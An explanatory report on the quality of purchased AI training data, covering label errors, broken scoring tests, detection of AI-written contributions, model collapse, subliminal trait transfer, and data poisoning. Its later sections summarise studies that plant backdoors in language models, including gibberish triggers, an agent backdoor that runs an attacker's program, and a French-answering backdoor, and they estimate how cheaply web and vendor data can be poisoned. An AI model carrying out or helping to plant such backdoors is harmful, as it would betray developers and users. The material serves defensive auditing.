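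Sometimes nobody has written down the labeling rules. RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, came without definitions of its categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had to write criteria before they could count the wrong labels. They reviewed the whole collection and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. A buyer who needed letters would have learned little from the overall rate and should have sampled each category separately.

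Preference ratings, where a person chooses the better of two answers, are even harder to check because reasonable people differ. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for wrong ratings in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three judges agreed on only 118 of them, and all three on only 38. The judges differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. A buyer and a vendor could disagree in the same way about whether a delivery meets its error limit, so the contract would need to name the judge as well as the limit.

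### Algorithms that flag likely errors

A buyer can use a model to find suspicious records instead of checking records at random. The standard method, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeats this until every record has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. From these predictions, it estimates how often one class is mislabeled as another, such as a tiger as a "cheetah", and how many labels are wrong in total. It then flags that number of records, starting with those whose given label seems least likely compared with the best alternative.

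In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten well-known test sets and had five people review each flagged item. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors. If those were all the errors, checking 5,440 random images would have found only about 320. Across the ten datasets, however, reviewers confirmed only 51% of flags on average, and even when all five agreed on a correction, it was occasionally wrong.

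Wrong labels also become harder to detect as training continues, because the model memorizes them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. After two passes through the training data, a model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels in a set where 39.4% were wrong. After 40 passes, they differed from 0.6%. A developer who looks for errors only after training could easily conclude that the data were clean.

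Li and colleagues' own method still works at that stage. It uses the gradient, the list of changes to the model's internal settings that would make a given label more likely. Once the model has learned a label, these changes become small, but their pattern across the settings remains. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the pattern fits better when the method relabels it "cat", so the method flags the photograph. In the set with 39.4% wrong labels, it flagged 28.9% of the records after 40 passes. On CIFAR-10 with this model, it detected an error rate between 54% and 96% of the true one, and at least 93% of its flags were correct. It flagged at most 1% of a clean dataset.

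The result is best read as a minimum, because the true rate of wrong labels could exceed a 2% limit even if the method flags only 1% of a delivery. If it flags 10%, the buyer has good grounds to complain. Confident learning came closer to the true rate, averaging 93% against the newer method's 74%, but more of its flags were wrong, and it took about 23 minutes of extra training while the newer method needed 14 seconds.

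Both methods look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data, so they have trouble finding plausible mistakes. On a dataset with 100 categories, Li and colleagues' method found 54% of the wrong labels that named a quite different kind of thing, but only 28% of those that named a similar one, which is the mistake experts mostly make.

A bigger limitation for post-training data is that both methods need a fixed list of possible labels, which a worked legal answer doesn't have. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, partly addresses this by looking at how 114 models answered preference and multiple-choice questions. When strong models keep "failing" a question that weak ones pass, the answer key is probably wrong. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land traced some errors to older datasets that benchmark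 makers had copied without checking, and a vendor who repackages a free dataset could inherit errors the same way.

For worked answers, the buyer can have an AI redo the task. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an AI auditor on 1,047 medical calculations, and at least four of the five flagged 279 of the reference answers (26.6%) as suspicious. Some of these answers used figures misread from the patient's notes. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed, but with so few cases, as many as a third of the flags could still be false alarms. The check is also weaker if the contributor used a similar model, because the auditor may repeat the same mistake.

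### Faulty tasks and scoring rules

Much post-training data uses a scoring rule in place of a label. The model attempts a task, the rule grades the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. A Scale AI researcher interviewed in 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* compares this to a teaching assistant who marks exams with a professor's marking scheme. The assistant doesn't need to be very clever, because the professor has already written down what earns marks. But an error in the scheme affects every exam, and a model may attempt the same task many times during training.

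Long marking schemes also leave more room for error. According to Huxiu, some tasks have 40 or 50 scoring conditions and a few have more than 100. If each condition has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is only 61%.

The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI has stopped using. Each of its 500 tasks describes a real bug in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the model has fixed it. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and discarding the flawed ones.

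The 138 tasks were the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are therefore known to be faulty. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set because the 138 tasks were not a random sample. The true figure may be higher than 16%, since choosing tasks this way finds tests that reject correct solutions but would mostly overlook tests that accept wrong ones.

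In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. The tests for one task covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one. A model trained on such tasks would be penalized for correct work.

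Three experts reviewed each task and missed these faults, probably because a narrow test looks reasonable next to the official solution. The fault appears only when the test rejects a different correct solution, and 64 attempts by a capable model produce many of those. A buyer of practice tasks could also run a strong model repeatedly on every task and have experts check the ones it keeps failing.

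OpenAI also dropped the set because models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that endorsement after finding flaws in roughly 30% of its tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Both tests were public and had many expert users, while a private set of training tasks gets far less scrutiny.

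Some of these flaws may be deliberate. Z Finance reports that certain data companies publish benchmarks with overly rigid tests so that models score badly, then sell data to the developers of those models.

### Testing data by training on them

After delivery, a developer can also measure whether the data help by doing an ablation run, which avoids arguments about individual labels. According to Z Finance, some Chinese developers test suppliers one by one this way and permanently blacklist those whose data don't help.

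Testing 20 suppliers is expensive because it takes 21 training runs, one with all the data and then one leaving out each supplier in turn. To save money, buyers often just look at the data or try it on a very small model, according to Z Finance. A small model may not be able to learn from difficult tasks that would help a large one.

The results are also noisy. If two models each solve about 60% of 500 test tasks and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a gain of less than about 6 points could easily be luck. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take nearly 5,000 tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the noise somewhat, but random differences between training runs add to it.

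Z Finance mentions batches that one developer praised after training and another rejected. Noise could explain this, but both developers could also be right, because the first one's model may have lacked a skill that the second one's already had. Overlap between datasets causes a similar problem. If two suppliers sell nearly the same tasks, removing either supplier's data changes little, and the developer might blacklist both even though it needs one of them.

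An ablation run measures the net effect of a dataset, so a batch with 3% wrong answers may still improve the model and pass. The result also depends on the test. If some of the test's answers are wrong, a model can lose points for correct answers. If the test is public, a vendor can raise the score by selling tasks that closely resemble it. Z Finance describes selling such tasks as an established business.

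Another weakness of a blacklist is that it usually names only the firm that signed the contract. In the Chinese order, that would be the main contractor, and the agents who organised the filler could work for another contractor the next week. A blacklist might also punish a vendor who delivered a mostly good dataset. If only a minority of the labels are wrong, removing the bad records can be more useful. In Li and colleagues' experiments, retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of images at random did not.

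### Could an exchange inspect better?

An exchange has some advantages over a single buyer. It handles many sellers' work, so it can notice when the same answers turn up in different orders. If it pays contributors directly, it can also refuse to pay for bad work. 红星新闻's *让普通人给机器人喂数据* (2026) describes a Chinese platform, 觅蜂派 (Mifengpai), that pays people to record themselves doing everyday tasks for robot training. Its software cuts footage where the hands are out of view, the person is resting or the movements are repetitive, and the platform pays only for the rest. The company's chairman says that more than 95% of the data it pays for is eventually usable, though this is the company's own figure. Legal answers would be much harder to screen this way, because the software looks for visible defects.

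An exchange could also check a dataset before the buyer sees it. In Li and colleagues' method, the owner computes a few numbers per record and sends only those to an auditor, who can count likely label errors without receiving the images. The method relies on the owner to compute the numbers honestly, and a seller with something to hide may not do so. The exchange could remove that weakness by running the computation on its own machines, but it would then have to hold the data.

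The advantage is smaller for made-to-order data. Huxiu reports that developers and vendors design some datasets together for a single developer's use, so an exchange could not spread the cost of checking over several buyers. An exchange also doesn't know what the developer's model already does well, and an ablation on the exchange's own model could give a different result from one on the developer's model.

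Some intermediaries can afford to inspect labels but have a reason not to. The main contractor in the Chinese order kept about 2 million yuan. Redoing 3,100 random items, even at the full price of 50 yuan each, would have cost 155,000 yuan, or about 8% of that. But if the check had exposed the filler, the contractor would have had to pay for the work again or lose the order. An exchange that earns a commission on each sale would be similarly tempted not to check.

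## Can a buyer tell when data sold as human work came from an AI?

### Contractors and vendors who use chatbots

Redoing a task can expose a wrong answer, but it can't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote a correct one, and some contributors take advantage of this. OpenAI's projects use contractors, sometimes more than ten thousand, to improve its models, for example by rating ChatGPT's answers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several had lost this work for using AI. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The dismissals don't show how common AI use is, because contractors who hide it well keep their jobs and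 some of those dismissed may be innocent.

Some vendors do the same thing in bulk. According to Z Finance, Chinese data companies ran large numbers of accounts on the strongest foreign models and collected their long, step-by-step reasoning. The companies tidied the format, had people spot-check the results, and sold them as advanced reasoning data, which brought some of them more than ten million yuan (about $1.4 million) within months. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher cited in the article, writes that apart from a few leading firms, small data startups sell almost nothing but synthetic data, which someone may glance at before delivery. To produce recordings of browser and computer use, many small shops run free personal accounts on AI platforms, so their costs are close to zero. Some buyers of the reasoning data probably know it came from an AI, since few human experts write out their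 reasoning at such length.

The measured rates of AI use come from cheaper work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise texts. They estimated from keystroke records and a trained classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey in the summer of 2025 and suspected AI use by 84% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk, but by only 8% of 50 on Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics. All the participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so the approval score did not help identify suspected AI users. The samples are small (8% is four people), but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses,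 so a coordinated group may have raised that platform's figure.

Buyers may also fail to notice AI-written data. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some AI-written answers.

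A signed promise is weak evidence too. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines applications to an American master's programme whose applicants had to attest that they had not used generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written.

### How detectors and watermarks work

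A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Chatbots choose likely words more often than people do, so the simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. More refined detectors compare probabilities. For example, Binoculars compares the scores of two closely related models, which helps to correct for topics where any writer would be predictable. Other detectors are classifiers trained on many examples of human and AI writing.

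People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences, which also makes their text predictable. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English-test essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged more than half as AI-written, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the essays' word choice, the detectors flagged far fewer, so an honest writer could have avoided suspicion by using AI.

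Newer results vary greatly between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English-editing service between 2018 and 2022, so ChatGPT could have had little part in writing them. They also tested the versions returned by the service's human editors. The table gives five of the results.

| Detector | Method | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | Edited manuscripts wrongly flagged |
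|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability of the words | 100% | 100% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison of probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to label documents as AI-written and MAGE less likely to, even though a person had written and revised every document. Binoculars flagged 0% of the documents, but a detector that never flagged anything would have had the same result.

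Commercial detectors also seem to rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. GPTZero flagged almost none of the 250- to 500-word admissions essays from before ChatGPT, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that it was biased against international applicants. Shorter texts may be riskier. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only below 300 words. Many answers in post-training data are shorter than that.

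Detectors that rarely flag human writing as AI tend to miss more AI text, especially if someone has disguised it. In Liang and colleagues' tests, detectors caught up to 100% of essays by an early version of ChatGPT, but at most 13% after one further instruction to use literary language. Current detectors may do better against that trick, but *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that detectors do poorly on short passages, on text where a person and an AI take turns, and on AI sentences that a person has edited. A contributor paid for an afternoon's work has time to make such edits. Some records, such as a choice between two answers, contain no prose for a detector to analyze.

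A watermark is a signal that an AI company adds to text as its model writes it. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, with a new split at every word, and the model chooses words from the favoured half slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 favoured words, give or take 7, so a text with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. This method rarely mistakes human writing for AI output, whatever the writer's level of English, because people's word choices have nothing to do with the key. But it works only if the model's developer added a watermark and lets the buyer check for it. A vendor can choose a model without one, and Velutharambath and colleagues note that paraphrasing weakens both watermarks and detectors.

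### How many honest workers would a detector accuse?

Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors and 5% of them, or 500, use a chatbot. A detector checks one piece of work from each contractor and flags 80% of the chatbot users, or 400 people. The number of honest contractors it also flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Honest workers accused | Honest share of everyone accused |
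|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 19% |
| 10% | 950 | 70% |
| 25% | 2,375 | 86% |

Even at a 1% false-positive rate, almost a fifth of the workers flagged are innocent, because there are 19 honest workers for every chatbot user. Repeated checks make this worse. If each contractor submits 50 tasks and the employer dismisses anyone with a single flag, an honest worker has a 39% chance of dismissal at that rate, and about 3,750 honest people would lose their work. Requiring five flags out of 50 would reduce that to one or two people, but only if the errors are independent. Often they won't be, because a worker whose ordinary style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again.

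Reviewers on the OpenAI projects don't use detectors. Cox quotes instructions that forbid GPTZero and similar tools as unreliable, and tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, and they must not tell the worker what made them suspicious. Judging by the admissions results, GPTZero may be more reliable than the instructions claim, at least for longer texts. Admissions officers who judged some of the same essays by eye did much worse than commercial detectors. Given one human-written and one AI-written essay, as classified by GPTZero, they would have rated the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time.

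Speed may also be a poor clue. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with about 6 for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. A chatbot would save much more time on a task that takes an expert several hours, but a careful cheat could wait before submitting.

A buyer can estimate what share of a delivery is AI-written, which is easier than determining whether a particular worker used AI, as an employer might need to. If a detector flags 1% of human texts, 70% of AI texts and 15% of the delivery, then the AI-written share a satisfies 0.70a + 0.01(1 − a) = 0.15, so a is about 20%. The buyer can demand a refund or a lower price without accusing any particular worker. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the detector actually flags 10% of human texts written in these contributors' style, the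 AI-written share is only about 8%.

To find the right rate, the buyer needs human text of the same kind, preferably from before chatbots. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to judge a whole collection of documents. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases and how much three small language models disagree about the text, then calculates how far the collection is from the older sample. A simple way of setting the threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended and had to be corrected. The method is designed for AI text that gets into a collection by accident, so a vendor who deliberately hides AI text might evade detection. A suitable sample from before 2022 may not exist for a new product such as accounting tasks with scoring rules.

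### If the answers are good, why does disclosure matter?

Synthetic data can be very useful. Z Finance reports that Chinese developers who trained on the output of stronger models quickly reached 80% to 90% of those models' performance. But a developer who knows that data is synthetic can generate it in-house or pay much less for it. A model that imitates a stronger one is also unlikely to surpass it without some independent check on the answers. Developers pay experts partly to get past this limit.

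A more famous worry is model collapse, in which models get worse over several generations because each one trains on the output of the last. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose an unusual tax rule applies to one accounting task in 10,000, and a model generates 10,000 tasks to train its successor. Even if the model generates every kind of task at the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 involves the rule. If none does, a successor that learns only from those tasks will never produce one that involves the rule, and neither will any later generation.

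In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models became worse at predicting the original text and began making errors the first model would never have made. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

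Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers usually add synthetic data to what they already have. In their experiments with small language models, errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they kept everything. They also prove a version of this for simple linear models. By the tenth generation, the newest data make up only a tenth of the total, so their random errors add about a hundredth as much to the squared error as the first generation's did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations follow. (The "real" data in the language experiments were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the original text was already synthetic.)

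*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even if a model trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data doesn't collapse, it can still end up worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That seems hard to reconcile with how well synthetic data have worked in practice, and Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from contamination in a small fine-tuning test. One purchase with 400 chatbot-written tasks is therefore unlikely to cause collapse. The larger risk is that a developer who relies on a stock of human data to keep training stable may have less of it than they contracted for.

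### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data can also carry traits of the model that wrote it, even if nothing in the text mentions those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything related to the trait. A "student" model trained on the remaining numbers also named owls as its favourite animal. The preference passed on when both models came from the same base model (the starting point for further training), but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

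Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal layout can fit those numbers best by shifting in the same direction, which makes it prefer owls too. The same direction has a different meaning in a different model, so Blank and colleagues expect no transfer.

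The claim that teacher and student must share a base model now looks slightly too strong, though subliminal learning is much weaker when they don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students under different settings on numbers from a teacher that favored a particular animal, and compared them with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When they came from different model families, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

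The traits can also be more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which a purchased dataset would not normally include. When Dubiński and colleagues transferred the backdoor through the written numbers alone, they used 4.5 million sequences. In an experiment closer to an ordinary purchase, they trained a student on 11,000 everyday answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters. The student's own letter counting improved from 27% to 44%, although the answers had nothing to do with counting.

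A contractor who secretly uses ChatGPT to write training data for OpenAI may come close to meeting the shared-model condition, depending on whether ChatGPT and the model being trained have a common base. The same could happen to a developer who builds on an open model and buys data from a vendor that uses the same one. The developer could check for this if the vendor named the model, but not from the label "synthetic" alone. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits from the changes that training made to the student model, without seeing the data. However, a developer can use this method only after paying for the data and training on them.

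### Evidence from outside the text

Records of the writing process are better evidence than style. Xu and Malkin's survey page logged keystrokes, copying and pasting. They treated participants as suspicious if they either copied a passage of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted something for every written question. A single paste means little, since 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once. One participant pasted an answer containing "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, but deleted those words before submitting, so a buyer who saw only the final answer would have missed them.

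Such logs miss people who retype a chatbot's answer from another screen, and they might miss software that imitates typing. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people retype, because it would save no time on a five-minute survey, but it would save a lot on expert work. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project where each task took several hours. Retyping a chatbot's answer would take minutes. A log of the whole process could still help detect retyping, because people usually revise a long answer as they compose it, but mostly type straight through when copying one.

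Blocking paste worked less well than recording it. When Xu and Malkin blocked paste on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI. About 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the page's code, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Keystroke logs therefore need a rule for missing data, because contributors could otherwise avoid scrutiny by turning off logging.

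Vendors can go further by supervising workers. The contractor in the iFeng feature had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. The software can't detect a phone lying next to the computer, so stronger evidence would require watching the room or bringing people into an office. That costs more and intrudes on honest workers, but it might be affordable for a sample of expensive tasks. The vendor could then compare each person's supervised and unsupervised work. A large drop in quality under supervision would be a reason to investigate, though nerves could also explain it. Supervision also can't guarantee good work, since one contractor told Cox they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose.

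Since nobody can create these records after the work is done, a buyer who wants them has to ask for them in the order.

The date alone can be enough to show that older material is human work, because few people used language models to write text before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported in July 2026 that ISBNdb, a book-database company, was offering AI developers old printed books as a source free of AI text. According to Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, the offer covered scans of 1,000 to a million books from before 2022, with a strict confidentiality agreement for every deal. 404 Media later reported that, nine days after its first report, ISBNdb said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page advertising the books was a "test of market interest".

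AI companies do buy printed books in bulk, however. 404 Media reporters hid a tracker in a rare book and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers cut off the bindings and scan the pages for AI training (*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it buys books through regular commercial markets. It is less clear that these companies choose old books because people wrote them. They may want text that isn't online.

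A printed book is good evidence of its own date, because forging thousands of old books would cost far more than they are worth as data. Digital files are easier to fake because anyone can change the date on a document. A startup's archive from 2019 is therefore convincing only if an independent party, such as an email or backup provider, can confirm when it received the files. Old material can't replace most of what developers now order from vendors. For example, a book from 2015 contains no ratings of a current model's answers, and any tax thresholds in it are out of date.

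## Is it easier to poison a model through a marketplace than through the open web?

A poisoner wants the model to misbehave, unlike a contributor who pastes in a chatbot's answers for the money, and could plant examples on web pages or get a job with a data vendor. An attacker on the web needs nobody's permission, but most of what they plant never reaches a training set. A vendor's contributor has to get hired first, but their work then goes almost directly into the training set. The web therefore suits an attacker who doesn't mind which developer they hit, while working for a vendor is better for targeting a particular one.

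### What it costs to poison web data

Many image datasets are just lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys them can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

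An attack can succeed with far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset (0.00025% of the total) to make a model misidentify one chosen picture, and this worked 60% of the time. They recommended that datasets include a hash of every image, so that anyone downloading the images could detect a swap. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

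Text can be poisoned in similar ways. Developers usually train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and a bad edit that is live when the copy is made stays in it even if an editor removes the edit minutes later. But Wikipedia is a tiny part of the text that language models learn from, and most of the rest comes from broad web crawls.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment planted on a crawled page would reach a training set. They simulated this on stored pages, without posting anything. They found that 3.4% of pages had comments, the software that extracts text kept 72% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that remove junk. Multiplied together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per crawled page. To get 250 comments into the training data, an attacker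 would have to try about 190,000 pages and post on the roughly 6,500 that have comment sections. Software could do this cheaply, though moderators might notice a campaign of that size.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens. The largest models would then be the hardest to attack, because they are trained on the most data.

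In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training set grow. The group, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

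A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn more from each example.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues taught a version of the open model Llama to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that a small number of poisoned examples often decides the outcome of other fine-tuning attacks too.

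But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, suggest that it does. They built agents that carry out tasks by running computer commands, and poisoned only the web text used to pretrain the underlying models. The poisoned documents stated, in ordinary prose, that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The other was a string so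 rare that the attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the developer's settings. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer Michael in German. When mixed with 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough for the model Qwen3-8B to learn it, but 400 were not. Clean data can even help the attacker, since another model learned nothing from 15,000 poisoned examples alone. The minimum number of poisoned examples appears to depend on the batch size, which is how many examples the model processes before each adjustment. In one set of runs, batches of 64 or fewer produced no backdoor. An outsider who doesn't know the batch size would have to plant extra examples to be safe.

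| Study | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command, company name in a file path | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command, rare string | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts |
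| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command, rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | Answer in German | 500 | Worked |

The percentages from Hu and colleagues are for their largest model after clean post-training, and they count a prompt if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment produced only a weak backdoor, and that result comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 documents is best read as evidence that poisoning doesn't get harder as datasets grow, not as the number needed for any backdoor an attacker might want.

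Larger models may be more or less vulnerable to poisoning than smaller ones. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, and found that instruction tuning removed more of the bias in larger models. One possible reason is that their comments had no secret trigger, so ordinary training could affect the biased behaviour.

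General damage, by contrast, depends on the corrupted share of the training text, so a large supply of good data does dilute ordinary bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models become at predicting clean text as that share grows.

### Can an inspector find 250 records?

Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a collection of 10 million, and the developer checks 5,000 at random. The sampling formula used earlier for wrong labels gives about a 12% chance that the sample includes at least one planted document, which the developer must then recognise. The table shows the chance of catching at least one of 250 planted records in datasets of different sizes.

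| Size of dataset | Inspector recognises 100% | Inspector recognises 10% | Inspector recognises 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 71% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 71% | 12% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 71% |

This favours bought data, because a typical order of expert tasks is far smaller than a web crawl. However, checking 5,000 of 10,000 records means paying for a second review of half the order. Inspectors may also recognise very few of the poisoned records they see. A page of gibberish is easy to spot, but one of Hu and colleagues' documents looked like a routine note about a software fix. An inspector who finds one of the poisoned invoice tasks will probably correct it as a mistake and carry on.

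The accounting order described earlier had only 50 poisoned tasks. The experiments above suggest that this may be too few to implant the backdoor, although the minimum for that backdoor is unknown.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Open web | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the supplier | Usually anonymous | A named vendor, though the contributor may be several subcontractors away |
| Cost of entry | Low: $60 a year for 40,000 images in the 2023 example | Passing the vendor's checks, after which the vendor pays the attacker |
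| Aiming at one buyer | Hard, although the trigger can be specific to one company | Easy if the contributor knows who the client is |
| Size of the dataset | Up to billions of documents | Often thousands of tasks, but hundreds of millions of messages in the Spirit archive |
| Buyers reached | Any developer that uses the same crawl | One for made-to-order work, possibly many for a resold dataset |
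| Tracing after discovery | A page address and date, but often no person | Contracts and payment records, if every firm in the chain kept them |

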